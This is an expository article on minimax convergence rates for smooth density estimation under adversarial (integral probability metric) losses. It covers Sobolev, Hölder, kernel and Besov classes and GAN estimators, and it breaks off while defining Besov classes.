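# Minimax rates for density estimation under adversarial losses, and whether GANs attain them

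## What is an adversarial loss, and what does a minimax rate measure?

Density estimation is the problem of estimating a probability distribution from a finite sample. A density is a nonnegative function p whose integral over any region is the probability of landing there. For example, the bell curve is a density on the line, and the area under it between 1 and 2 is the probability of a value between 1 and 2. A statistician has n independent samples X_1, …, X_n from an unknown distribution P and must estimate P under a mild assumption, usually that its density is smooth. Histograms give a crude estimate, and kernel estimates improve on it by placing a small bump at every sample and adding the bumps up.

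Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and co-authors introduced in 2014, approach the same problem differently. One neural network, the generator, turns random noise into artificial samples. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those samples from real data, and training adjusts the generator until the two are hard to distinguish. GANs are best known for making pictures, but a generator fitted to n samples is also an estimate of the distribution they came from. We can therefore ask how far that estimate is from the true distribution and how quickly the error shrinks as n grows. Liang (2018), in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, framed this question in terms of classical statistics, and Singh, Uppal and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses*, improved on the initial answer.

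### Measuring distance with test functions

"How far" needs a distance between distributions. Choose a class F of functions, called test functions, and compare the averages that P and Q give to each of them. The adversarial loss is the largest gap:

d_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of |E_P f − E_Q f|

Here E_P f is the average of f(X) when X comes from P, and "sup" is the largest value, or the smallest upper bound if no function attains a maximum. The older name for this loss is integral probability metric (IPM). Singh and colleagues prefer "adversarial loss" because the formula describes an adversary who picks the test function that best separates the true distribution from the estimate.

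Everything depends on F. If F contains only the function f(x) = x, the loss compares means and ignores the rest, so two very different distributions with equal means lie at distance zero. Richer classes give the familiar distances:

| Loss | Test functions |
|---|---|
| Total variation | Indicators: 1 on some set, 0 off it |
| Wasserstein-1 | 1-Lipschitz functions, whose value changes by at most the distance moved |
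| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Functions of norm at most 1 in a kernel space |
| Sobolev loss | Functions whose derivatives up to order β have a bounded mean square |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, so it runs from 0 to 1. Some papers, including *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009), instead define it as the largest difference between the expected values under P and Q of any one function with values between −1 and 1. This exactly doubles the number but doesn't change the rate.

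By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, Wasserstein-1 also equals the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q, which is why it is nicknamed the "earth mover's distance".

MMD starts from a kernel k(x, y), a number that measures how similar two points are. The kernel space consists of weighted sums of the functions k(·, y) and their limits, with a norm that the kernel also supplies. The attraction is that the adversary's problem has a closed solution. With X, X′ independent draws from P and Y, Y′ independent draws from Q,

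MMD² = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, Y) + E k(Y, Y′).

A larger class gives a stronger loss because the adversary has more functions to choose from. If F is contained in F′, then d_F ≤ d_F′, so any estimate that converges under d_F′ also converges under d_F. If F is instead contained in a multiple cF′, then d_F ≤ c·d_F′, and convergence carries over in the same way. For example, a 1-Lipschitz function on the unit cube in d dimensions varies by at most √d, so Wasserstein-1 is at most √d times total variation. No constant multiple of Wasserstein-1 bounds total variation in return.

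### Two point masses

Let P put all its mass at 0 on the line, and Q all its mass at a point h away. For total variation, the indicator of the set {0} has average 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the loss is 1 for every h other than zero. For Wasserstein-1, no 1-Lipschitz function can change by more than h between the two points, and f(x) = x changes by exactly h, so the loss is h. For MMD with the Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), the closed formula gives √(2 − 2exp(−h²/2)).

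| Distance h | Total variation | Wasserstein-1 | MMD (Gaussian kernel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.41 |

Suppose the true distribution and its estimate each put all their mass on a single value, such as the brightness of a pixel. An error of 0.01 in that value is invisible, but total variation is the same as for an error of 10. Wasserstein-1 is proportional to the error. MMD is close to Wasserstein-1 for small errors, then levels off at √2 because points more than a few kernel widths apart are all about equally dissimilar.

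### Smoothness as the decay of frequencies

No method can estimate an arbitrary density well under a strong loss, so the theory assumes that P has a smooth density. The most convenient definition of smoothness uses Fourier coefficients. Any reasonable density on the unit cube is a sum of waves, one for each vector z of integers, and waves with larger |z| oscillate faster. The coefficient c_z(P), the average of exp(−2πi z·X) when X is drawn from P, measures how much of wave z the density contains.

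Differentiating a wave of frequency z multiplies it by a factor proportional to |z|. Differentiating α times multiplies it by |z|^α, up to a constant. So a density has α derivatives of bounded mean square when

Σ |z|^(2α) |c_z(P)|² ≤ L²

for some constant L. This is the Sobolev class of smoothness α (for functions that match up at opposite faces of the cube). In the course notes *Sobolev functions and ellipsoids*, the one-dimensional version appears as an ellipsoid: each coefficient has its own axis, and the axes shorten as the frequency rises. The inequality forces every coefficient below L|z|^(−α). With α = 2, the coefficient at frequency 100 can be at most L/10,000. A smooth density is therefore one whose fine detail is nearly absent, and an estimator can drop the high frequencies at little cost.

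Hölder classes require the same regularity at every point rather than on average. Besov classes measure regularity scale by scale, so they can include densities that are smooth in most places and jagged in a few.

Test functions have a smoothness of their own, β, and here the Fourier picture pays off. Suppose F is the set of functions with Σ |z|^(2β) |f_z|² ≤ 1, where f_z are the coefficients of f. The gap E_P f − E_Q f is a sum of products of f_z with the differences between the coefficients of P and Q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its largest value over F is

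d_F(P, Q) = ( Σ |z|^(−2β) |c_z(P) − c_z(Q)|² )^(1/2),

with the sum over all z except 0, where P and Q always agree. So β acts as a discount on fine detail. When β = 1, an error at frequency 10 counts a tenth as much as an equal error at frequency 1; when β = 3 it counts a thousandth as much. When β = 0 there is no discount, and the loss is the ordinary mean-square (L²) distance between densities. (Total variation also belongs at β = 0, with bounded functions in place of functions of bounded mean square.) Larger β means a smaller class of test functions and a weaker loss.

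### Minimax risk, and how to read an exponent

Fix a loss d_F and a class of distributions, say the densities of smoothness α. An estimator is any rule that turns n samples into a distribution P̂. Its error depends on the luck of the sample, so take the average. The average still depends on P, so take the worst P in the class. The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case error that any rule can achieve:

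R_n = inf over P̂ of sup over P of E d_F(P, P̂)

We usually cannot calculate R_n exactly, but we can find how fast it shrinks as n grows. The standard argument, which the lecture notes *Minimax Theory* set out in full, bounds R_n from above and below. The worst-case error of any particular estimator is an upper bound. For a lower bound, we choose finitely many distributions in the class that are at least a distance s apart under the loss, but so similar that we cannot reliably tell from n samples which one produced the data. An estimator that always came within s/2 of the true distribution would let us identify it, so no such estimator exists, and the risk must be at least a constant times s. If both bounds are constant multiples of n^(−r), the minimax rate is n^(−r).

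If the error with n samples is C·n^(−r), halving it takes 2^(1/r) times as much data. At the parametric rate n^(−1/2), which is usual when the unknown is a fixed list of numbers such as a mean and a variance, halving the error takes four times as much data. At n^(−1/7), it takes 2^7 = 128 times as much, and cutting the error to a tenth takes ten million times as much.

Under the classical L² results that Singh and colleagues review, the exponent 1/7 is the best possible for a density with one derivative in five dimensions. In fifty dimensions the exponent falls to 1/52, and halving the error would take about 4.5 quadrillion times the data. This slowdown is called the curse of dimensionality. A weaker loss reduces it by an amount that depends on α, β and d together, but partly because the loss is less demanding, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the loss. Liang notes that in his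 own theorem the rate improves as β grows, but under a weaker measure of success.

### The GAN as an estimator

Let U be random noise with a simple distribution, such as uniform or Gaussian, and let g_θ be a neural network with weights θ. The output g_θ(U) has some distribution P_θ, the pushforward of the noise. Write P_n for the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each training sample. The GAN estimate is the P_θ whose weights solve

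minimise over θ: d_F(P_θ, P_n) = max over f in F of { E f(g_θ(U)) − (1/n) Σ f(X_i) }

where F is now the set of functions that the discriminator network can compute. (The absolute value disappears if F contains −f whenever it contains f.) In practice the first average also comes from a finite number m of generated samples.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, turned this into a training procedure for Wasserstein-1. Their algorithm takes five gradient steps on the discriminator for each step on the generator, in batches of 64, and clips each discriminator weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after every discriminator step. Clipping keeps the network's slopes under some bound K, so the discriminator's estimate is at most K times the true Wasserstein-1 distance. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" but kept it because it was simple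 and worked. A trained generator is therefore not exactly the estimator in the formula, because the discriminator class is not the full Lipschitz class and alternating gradient steps need not find the minimum. Singh and colleagues, like most theorists in this area, analyse the exact minimiser, and they concede that perfect optimisation may be a strong assumption.

Goodfellow's original objective was a classifier's log-loss rather than a gap between averages. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, recount that with an optimal discriminator this objective equals, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences of P and Q from their half-and-half mixture. KL(P‖Q) is the integral of p·log(p/q), and maximum likelihood approximately minimises it. Total variation, KL and Jensen–Shannon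 are all stronger than Wasserstein-1.

Some losses don't measure how far apart two distributions are when their supports are disjoint. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in the plane, where the data lie uniformly on a vertical segment through the origin and the generator produces a parallel segment a distance |θ| to one side. The Wasserstein-1 distance is |θ|, which shrinks steadily as the generator improves. For every nonzero θ, however, total variation is 1, Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 and KL divergence is infinite. These three losses are the same whether the generator is close or far off, so they give gradient descent no useful gradient.

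For GANs, there is good reason to think that the supports of the data and model distributions often do not overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that when the noise has fewer dimensions than the data, the outputs of a standard network fill a set of zero volume, so P_θ has no density. If the data also lie on a thin surface, and the two surfaces do not line up exactly (almost any small random shift prevents it), then KL is infinite in both directions and Jensen–Shannon is at its maximum, however close the surfaces are. Arjovsky and Bottou also trained an image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in under 50 iterations, even when the images looked good. The traditional remedy is to add noise to the model so that a density exists, but Arjovsky and colleagues cite work in which the best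 noise level was about 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to blur the images.

None of this discredits total variation or KL for densities that spread over the whole cube, where classical statistics uses them without difficulty.

### A density or a sampler

A kernel estimate is a formula that gives the estimated density at any point x. A GAN generates new points but usually provides no way to compute their density. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, use an older distinction from statistics between prescribed models, which specify a likelihood, and implicit models, which specify only a procedure for generating data. Weather simulators and population-genetics simulators are also implicit models. Sampling is easy with an implicit model but awkward with a prescribed one. Liang points out that drawing samples efficiently from the optimal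 explicit estimators is impractical in high dimensions.

Singh and colleagues apply density estimation rates to samplers by measuring the loss between P and the distribution of the sampler's output, with the training data held fixed. They prove, under some conditions, that sampling is statistically no easier than density estimation. Their argument is that a good sampler can generate a huge artificial dataset, and an ordinary density estimator fitted to that dataset will be nearly as accurate as the sampler. One condition, which they call "the most mysterious", is that near-optimal samplers produce distributions inside the smooth class. This condition matters less than it seems for an adversarial loss, because the testing argument behind the lower bound uses little more than the triangle inequality. The bound therefore covers estimates of any form, including those without a density, so no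 GAN can beat the minimax rate over the class.

It is much less obvious whether a GAN, which chooses the generator that minimises d_F to the training data, can reach the best rate achievable by any method. The best estimators exploit the smoothness of P, but the GAN objective measures only distance to the raw training points and does not account for smoothness. A generator that reproduced those n points exactly would have zero training loss, but its total variation distance from any P with a density would be 1, however large n is.

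## How fast can a smooth density be estimated under a smooth adversarial loss?

Smoothness in the density and smoothness in the test functions both speed up estimation, and for Sobolev classes on the unit cube we know by how much. If the density has smoothness α and the test functions have smoothness β, the minimax rate is

n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)) or n^(−1/2), whichever is slower.

Liang proved this, as did Singh and colleagues. Setting β = 0 gives the classical L² rate n^(−α/(2α+d)), the source of the exponents 1/7 and 1/52 quoted earlier. The rate is parametric for β > d/2, and parametric up to a logarithmic factor at β = d/2.

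It helps to turn the rate around and ask how many samples an error of ε requires. For β below d/2 the answer, up to constants, is

n = ε^(−2 − (d−2β)/(α+β)).

The 2 in the exponent is the same as for any parametric problem, and the fraction is what the dimension adds. A smoother density or a smoother loss makes the fraction smaller, but only smoothness comparable to d makes it much smaller. With d = 1,000, α = 2 and β = 1, the fraction is about 333, so an error of 0.1 takes about 10^335 samples. With the same d and β, α would have to be 498 for 10,000 samples to be enough.

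### The upper bound: drop the high frequencies

The orthogonal series estimator averages waves over the sample. For every frequency z whose coordinates are all at most ζ in size, it estimates the Fourier coefficient c_z(P) by

ĉ_z = (1/n) Σ exp(−2πi z·X_i),

and it sets every other coefficient to zero. Singh and colleagues point out that this is the same as a kernel estimate with a particular kernel (a product of sinc functions) of width 1/ζ, so cutting at frequency ζ amounts to blurring the data over a distance 1/ζ.

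The Fourier formula for the loss splits the squared error into two sums:

d_F(P, P̂)² = Σ over kept z of |z|^(−2β) |c_z − ĉ_z|² + Σ over dropped z of |z|^(−2β) |c_z|².

The sum over dropped frequencies is the squared bias. Each of its terms equals |z|^(−2(α+β)) times |z|^(2α)|c_z|². The first factor is at most ζ^(−2(α+β)) because |z| > ζ for every dropped frequency, and the second factors add up to at most L² by the definition of the Sobolev class. The bias is therefore at most L·ζ^(−(α+β)). The factor ζ^(−α) arises because a smooth density has little high-frequency content, and ζ^(−β) arises because smooth test functions give that content little weight.

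The sum over kept frequencies is noise. Each ĉ_z is an average of n independent numbers of absolute value 1, so its variance is at most 1/n, and the expected sum is at most (1/n) Σ |z|^(−2β). About r^(d−1) frequencies lie at distance r from the origin, so Σ |z|^(−2β) grows like the integral of r^(d−1−2β) from 1 to ζ. For β below d/2, this integral is ζ^(d−2β) up to a constant. Taking the square root bounds the noise by a constant times (ζ^(d−2β)/n)^(1/2).

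Raising ζ lowers the bias and raises the noise. The two are equal when

ζ^(−2(α+β)) = ζ^(d−2β)/n, that is, ζ^(2α+d) = n.

So the best cut is ζ = n^(1/(2α+d)), and the error there is ζ^(−(α+β)) = n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)).

A truncated series can take negative values, so it may not be a density. It can be replaced with the closest density in the class under d_F, or a nearly closest one if no closest one exists. By the triangle inequality, this at most doubles the error, so the rate is unchanged.

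### The switch at β = d/2

The exponent (α+β)/(2α+d) equals 1/2 when β = d/2. This threshold does not depend on α because the noise sum involves β and d but not the density.

When β is above d/2, the discount |z|^(−2β) shrinks faster than the number of frequencies grows, so the sum over all frequencies converges and the total noise is of order n^(−1/2) even if we keep every frequency. We then don't need P to be smooth, so α doesn't matter, and the empirical distribution attains n^(−1/2) for any P. When β is below d/2, the sum diverges and most of the noise comes from the highest frequencies we keep, so we have to drop all frequencies above some cutoff. The error this adds depends on α.

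At β = d/2, the integrand is 1/r, so each doubling of the frequency adds the same amount of noise and the sum grows like log ζ. The series estimator's error is therefore of order (log n / n)^(1/2), slightly worse than n^(−1/2). Neither version of the theorem shows this. Liang's notation omits logarithmic factors. Singh and colleagues give explicit constants, but one has d − 2β in its denominator and becomes infinite at β = d/2.

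### The lower bound: densities that n samples cannot separate

A cleverer estimator might still do better, so we need an argument that covers all of them. The n^(−1/2) part needs only two densities, the uniform density and

p(x) = 1 + cos(2πx_1)/√(2n),

which has a ripple along one coordinate. The ripple is so faint that, however we use n samples to guess which density produced them, our two error probabilities add up to at least 0.73. Yet the densities are 1/(2√n) apart under the loss, since a wave of frequency 1 suffers no discount for any β. Every estimator therefore has a worst-case error of at least about 0.09/√n, whatever α and β are. Liang's proof is the same, with a smooth bump in place of the cosine.

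For the slower part of the rate we perturb many coefficients at once. Give every frequency up to ζ a sign τ_z = ±1, and set

p_τ(x) = 1 + (a/√n) Σ τ_z φ_z(x),

where the φ_z are sines and cosines scaled to mean square 1 and a is a small constant. There are about ζ^d signs to choose. The size n^(−1/2) is the natural one, because it is the accuracy with which n samples determine a single coefficient.

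These densities must belong to the Sobolev class, so the sum of |z|^(2α) times their squared coefficients must stay bounded. This sum is about a²ζ^(2α+d)/n, which is bounded as long as ζ is at most n^(1/(2α+d)). We set ζ = n^(1/(2α+d)), the same cutoff as in the upper bound.

Next, n samples must be too few to identify the signs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between p_τ and the uniform density is at most about 2a²ζ^d/n per sample, or 2a²ζ^d for all n samples. By the Varshamov–Gilbert bound from coding theory, we can choose at least 2^(ζ^d/8) sign patterns, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of their signs. Identifying one of these patterns takes information proportional to ζ^d. If a is small, the samples provide only a small fraction of that information, so by Fano's inequality any guess will usually be wrong.

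It remains to measure how far apart the patterns are. Two of them differ in at least ζ^d/8 coefficients, each by 2a/√n, and the loss discounts each difference by a factor of order ζ^(−β) at worst. So the separation is at least a constant times

ζ^(−β) (ζ^d/n)^(1/2) = ζ^(−β) · ζ^(−α),

where the equality uses n = ζ^(2α+d). This is the error of the series estimator, so the two halves of the proof meet.

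### Keeping the perturbed densities positive

The argument above has a gap, because it doesn't ensure that p_τ is nonnegative, as a density must be. Singh and colleagues explicitly require positivity in their lower bound. In the worst case, all ζ^d waves line up at one point and add up to about ζ^d/√n. This sum is small only if ζ^d is less than √n, which with ζ = n^(1/(2α+d)) means α > d/2. Their main text states the rate for all α ≥ 0, but the Fourier proof in the appendix covers only α > d/2. In ten dimensions that requires more than five derivatives, and for image-like data it excludes every realistic case.

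They connect the condition to a known limit on the equivalence between density estimation and a simpler problem, the Gaussian sequence model, and conclude that low smoothness needs a finer analysis. In the Gaussian sequence model, which statisticians often use in place of density estimation, we observe each coefficient plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/n. The two problems are equivalent for large samples when α is above d/2, but the equivalence can break down below it.

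But the rate still holds at low smoothness, because the difficulty comes from using waves, which extend over the whole cube and can add up at a point. Liang instead divides the cube into ζ^d cells of side 1/ζ and, in each cell, either adds a bump of height aζ^(−α) or leaves the density at 1. Each bump integrates to zero, so the total probability stays at 1. The bumps don't overlap, so the density stays within aζ^(−α) of 1 everywhere, which keeps it positive for every α.

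The rest of the proof carries over. The integral of a squared bump is about a²ζ^(−2α−d) = a²/n, so a bump is about as hard to detect from the data as a change to one Fourier coefficient was. To separate two densities, we use a test function with a bump of height about ζ^(−β) in each cell, whose sign matches the difference between the densities there. Its integral against that difference is of order ζ^(−β)·ζ^(−α) times the share of cells in which the densities differ, which is at least an eighth.

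As printed, Liang's bump is a smooth hump minus a constant, cut off at the edge of the cell, so it jumps there and isn't smooth. It can easily be replaced with any smooth function that fades to zero at the edges and has mean zero, such as the derivative of a standard hump.

The bumps and the test functions built from them are smooth in the Hölder sense, at every point and not just on average, so the lower bound also holds for Hölder densities and Hölder test functions. The upper bound extends too, because a Hölder class fits inside a multiple of the Sobolev class with the same smoothness. With β = 1, these bounds cover the Wasserstein-1 distance.

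Bumps also give the lower bound at β = d/2. The construction uses smooth, mutually orthogonal bumps (wavelets) of every size from 1 down to 1/ζ, each with a coefficient of order n^(−1/2). At frequency r there are about r^d bumps, and the loss weights their squared coefficients by r^(−d), so each of the roughly log n scales adds about 1/n to the squared separation. Testing the sign of each coefficient separately gives a lower bound of order (log n / n)^(1/2), which matches the series estimator's rate. So for mean-square test functions, no estimator can remove the logarithm.

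### Densities that touch zero

Every density in these constructions is close to uniform, but the upper bound covers the whole Sobolev class, including densities that vanish on part of the cube. So under an adversarial loss, allowing densities to vanish does not slow the minimax rate.

This fails for the other Wasserstein distances. Wasserstein-p weights each unit of mass moved by the p-th power of the distance and takes a p-th root of the total, and for p above 1 it is not an adversarial loss. Niles-Weed and Berthet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth densities in Wasserstein distance*, found that if the density stays above a fixed positive constant, the rate is n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)) for every p in three or more dimensions, the same as in the theorem above with β = 1. In two dimensions they have an upper bound of n^(−1/2) log n and a lower bound of n^(−1/2). If the density can be arbitrarily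 close to zero, the rate is strictly worse for every p ≥ 2. With d = 10, α = 2 and p = 2, the exponent falls from 3/14 to at most 1/6, and an error of 0.1 requires at least a million samples instead of 46,000.

For example, suppose the density consists of two clumps with empty space between them, and we misjudge the share of mass in one clump by δ. Correcting this error means moving mass δ across the gap. The Wasserstein-1 distance is therefore proportional to δ, but the Wasserstein-2 distance is proportional to √δ, which is much larger when δ is small.

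### What ten dimensions cost, and what the raw sample does

For d = 10, α = 2 and a target error of 0.1, the table compares the best rate with the empirical distribution's rate of n^(−β/d), ignoring constants and logarithms.

| β | Best exponent | Samples, best rate | Samples, empirical distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/7 | 10,000,000 | Never |
| 1 | 3/14 | 46,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 3,200 | 100,000 |
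| 3 | 5/14 | 630 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 100 | 100 |

The task gets easier down each column partly because the loss gets weaker. Comparing across a row is fairer because the loss stays the same. With β = 1, smoothing reduces the requirement by a factor of about 200,000.

The absolute numbers are not very reliable. For 46,000 samples, the formula gives a cutoff of ζ ≈ 2. An estimator that keeps frequencies from −2 to 2 in each of ten coordinates has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, coefficients. Its noise bound for β = 1, computed with all constants included, is about 3.4 instead of 0.1. The rates describe how the error shrinks as n grows, but they omit constants that are huge in ten dimensions.

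The empirical distribution's rate comes from the gaps between the samples. In a cube of dimension d, n points leave gaps of width about n^(−1/d). A test function of smoothness β can be zero at every sample and still rise to about n^(−β/d) in the gaps. If P is uniform, the function's average is of order n^(−β/d) under P but zero under the empirical distribution. The uniform density is as smooth as a density can be, so assuming that P is smooth doesn't improve the empirical distribution's rate.

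Schreuder (2020), in *Bounding the expectation of the supremum of empirical processes*, proved a matching upper bound for Hölder test functions and every distribution on a bounded region. The bound is n^(−β/d) for β below d/2, n^(−1/2) log n at d/2, and n^(−1/2) above. The proof replaces the infinite class of test functions with a finite list that contains a close approximation to each one. A list accurate to within τ has about exp(τ^(−d/β)) members. Stopping the approximation at accuracy τ leaves an error of order τ, and sampling noise over the list adds about n^(−1/2)·τ^(1−d/(2β)) when β is below d/2. These two errors are equal at τ = n^(−β/d).

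Liang also states this rate for mean-square Sobolev test functions, but it can't be right as written for that class when β is at most d/2. The class contains arbitrarily tall spikes, because a spike can grow taller without increasing its norm if it also becomes narrow enough. A spike centred on a data point can have an arbitrarily large average under the empirical distribution while its average under P is close to zero, so the loss is infinite for every n. Requiring the test functions to stay between −1 and 1 doesn't fix the rate, because a function with a very narrow spike of height 1 at every data point gives a loss close to 1. The last column of the table therefore refers to Hölder test functions. The series estimator avoids this problem because the spikes are high-frequency and a truncated series has no high frequencies.

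When α = 0, the exponent (α+β)/(2α+d) equals β/d, so the best rate is the same as the empirical distribution's rate. The smoothed estimate converges strictly faster than the empirical distribution for any α > 0 and β < d/2.

### One cut for every loss

The best cut, ζ = n^(1/(2α+d)), does not depend on β. At the cut frequency, the loss shrinks bias and noise by the same factor, so ζ^(−2β) appears on both sides of the balancing equation and cancels. The same estimate is therefore rate-optimal under L², Wasserstein-1 and every smoother Sobolev loss.

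This is useful because α is unknown in practice and the cut depends on it. Singh and colleagues choose ζ by cross-validation under the L² loss, where tuning is a well-understood problem. The squared L² error of an estimate p̂ is

∫p̂² − 2∫p̂p + ∫p².

We can compute the first term, and the last doesn't depend on the estimate. The middle term contains the average of p̂ under P. We estimate this by evaluating, at each sample, the density estimate built from the other n − 1 samples, then averaging the results. The ζ that minimises the resulting score is known to give the optimal L² rate for every α, and we don't need to know α to find it.

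To transfer this to smoother losses, they show that the worst-case error under smoothness β is at most a constant times ζ^(−β) times the worst-case L² error at the same ζ. They prove this only for a fixed ζ, but the cross-validated ζ depends on the data, so the argument has a gap. The gap looks harmless, because cross-validation tends to leave out a band of frequencies around r only when the total squared size of their coefficients is below the noise of estimating them, about r^d/n. Under the smoother loss, the omission then adds at most about r^(d−2β)/n to the squared error, which the bound already allows for when β is below d/2.

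For each Wasserstein distance, Niles-Weed and Berthet also construct an estimator that adapts to unknown smoothness. In three or more dimensions it loses a factor of log n, and it needs an estimate of the density's norm in advance.

Tuning directly against the smoother loss would not make the problem easier. In a 2019 follow-up, Liang studied estimating only d_F(P, Q) from n samples of each distribution. For β below d/2, the best error lies between n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)) and the same quantity times log log n / log n, so estimating the distance between two distributions is about as hard as learning one of them.

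### Who proved what

Liang (2017), in *How Well Can Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Densities*, was the first to ask how the smoothness of the density and that of the test functions act together. That draft contains the lower bound n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)), once in the Gaussian sequence model and once directly for Hölder densities. Its upper bound was too weak:

n^(−(α+β)/(2(α+β)+d)).

Liang used the same truncated series but got a slower rate by bounding the noise too loosely. The bound, ζ^d/n, counts errors at every kept frequency in full, because Liang applied the discount |z|^(−2β) to the bias but not to the noise. Balancing the two gives a lower cutoff, ζ = n^(1/(2(α+β)+d)), which does depend on β and smooths too much.

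As Liang remarked, the two exponents are close when d is large, but the difference matters in moderate dimensions. With d = 10, α = 2 and β = 1, the weak bound requires about 215,000 samples to reach an error of 0.1, where 46,000 suffice. When α was below 2β²/(d − 2β), the weak bound was also worse than the empirical distribution's rate of n^(−β/d), so it was unclear whether a little smoothness helped at all. For β = 4 in ten dimensions, the weak bound improved on the empirical distribution only if the density had more than 16 derivatives.

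Shashank Singh, Ananya Uppal, Boyue Li, Chun-Liang Li, Manzil Zaheer and Barnabás Póczos closed the gap in 2018 by keeping the discount in the noise term. They stated the result for any basis of bounded functions and any pattern of decay in the coefficients, so one bound covers Sobolev classes and many kernel losses. Liang made the same correction in a revised paper that circulated in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2021, describing it as a change to one line of the original argument and acknowledging that Singh and colleagues had also made it. The revision also adds the explicit two-density proof of the n^(−1/2) lower bound.

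The optimal upper bound predates this work. Liang credits Mair and Ruymgaart (1996), in *Statistical Inverse Estimation in Hilbert Scales*, with obtaining it in a slightly different setting. A Hilbert scale is a family of norms ordered by how much smoothness they measure, such as the Sobolev norms of all orders, including negative ones. The Fourier formula for the adversarial loss, with its weights |z|^(−2β), is the Sobolev norm of order −β of the difference between two densities. Researchers on inverse problems, who try to recover a function from noisy measurements of some transform of it, were already used to measuring error in the weaker norms of such a scale. The new idea in 2017 was to treat a GAN's discriminator as such a norm.

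### Kernel losses

For maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a bounded kernel, the parametric rate holds for every distribution, and the proof takes one line. Substitute P and the empirical distribution P_n into the closed formula for MMD² and take the expectation over the sample. The terms collapse to

E MMD²(P, P_n) = (E k(X, X) − E k(X, X′)) / n,

where X and X′ are independent draws from P. For the Gaussian kernel k(X, X) = 1, so the expected MMD is at most 1/√n. One hundred samples give an expected error of at most 0.1 in ten dimensions or in ten thousand, with no assumption about smoothness.

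Singh and colleagues use Fourier analysis to obtain the parametric rate n^(−1/2) for kernels that depend only on x − y. Such a kernel weights each frequency by its own factor, and the rate holds for all distributions whenever the squared weights have a finite sum. For a Sobolev loss the squared weights are |z|^(−2β), and their sum is finite exactly when β > d/2. In that range the Sobolev class is the unit ball of a kernel space with a bounded kernel, so the parametric case of the minimax theorem is a result about MMD.

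Such a fast rate is possible because fine detail in the density barely affects the loss. On the unit interval, the density 1 + cos(6πx) oscillates between 0 and 2 three times. Its distance from uniform is 0.32 in total variation but only 0.004 in MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 1. An estimate with an MMD error of 0.01 could therefore leave out the oscillation entirely.

Liang's second theorem covers kernel losses that need not be so weak. Given a base distribution π, we can expand a kernel as

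k(x, y) = Σ t_i ψ_i(x) ψ_i(y),

where the functions ψ_i are orthonormal under π and the weights t_i decrease. The weights take the place of |z|^(−2β). Suppose that t_i shrinks like i^(−κ), and that the density of P relative to π has coefficients θ_i for which Σ t_i^(−λ) θ_i² is bounded, so that a larger λ means a smoother density. Suppose also that ψ_i(X)² has a bounded average, for all i and all P in the class. Then a truncated series has error of order

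n^(−(λ+1)κ/(2λκ+2)) or n^(−1/2), whichever is slower.

Substituting κ = 2β/d and λ = α/β recovers the Sobolev rate. The switch to the parametric rate occurs at κ = 1, which corresponds to β = d/2. The theorem gives only an upper bound, but the Sobolev case shows that it cannot be improved in general.

The slow branch never applies to the kernels people normally use, which are bounded. The sum of the t_i equals the average of k(x, x) under π, which is finite for a bounded kernel, and a finite sum requires κ above 1. The slow branch describes classes of test functions too rich for any bounded kernel, such as Sobolev classes with β below d/2. For these classes, the theorem gives a rate that depends on κ rather than on the number of coordinates d. If π is supported on a surface inside a larger space, κ reflects the dimension of the surface.

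## What changes when a density is smooth in some places and rough in others?

In a country with a minimum wage, the density of hourly wages is smooth over most of its range but jumps at the legal minimum. Sobolev classes describe such a density poorly because, under the mean-square definition, one jump limits it to half a derivative, however smooth it is elsewhere. Besov classes describe it better, but kernel and series estimators are often not optimal over these classes. Uppal, Singh and Póczos (2019) worked out how far they fall short of the optimal rate in *Nonparametric Density Estimation and Convergence of GANs under Besov IPM Losses*.

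### From Haar wavelets to Besov classes

A Fourier wave extends over the whole cube, so its coefficient can't tell us where the density is rough. A wavelet is a short wave with a location as well as a scale. The simplest are the Haar wavelets on the unit interval. The "mother" wavelet ψ equals 1 on the left half of the interval and −1 on the right half. At scale j there are 2^j copies, each squeezed into an interval of length 2^(−j):

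ψ_jk(x) = 2^(j/2) ψ(2^j x − k), for k = 0, …, 2^j − 1.

Together with the constant function, the Haar wavelets ψ_jk form an orthonormal basis. The coefficient b_jk of a density is the average of ψ_jk(X), which is 2^(j/2) times the difference between the probabilities of the left and right halves of the k-th interval. If the density is constant on that interval, the coefficient is zero.

The ramp 1/2 + x and the step that equals 1.5 to the left of 1/3 and 0.75 to the right are both densities on the unit interval. At scale j, the ramp has 2^j coefficients, all of size 2^(−3j/2)/4. The step has one nonzero coefficient, of size 2^(−j/2)/4, for the interval that contains 1/3. At scale 10, the ramp has 1,024 coefficients of 0.0000076 and the step has one of 0.0078. The absolute values have the same sum for both densities, but the ramp's roughness is spread evenly over the unit interval, while the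 step's is concentrated at 1/3.

A Besov class of smoothness α and index p contains the functions whose coefficients satisfy, at every scale j,

2^(j(α + d/2 − d/p)) · (Σ_k |b_jk|^p)^(1/p) ≤ L.

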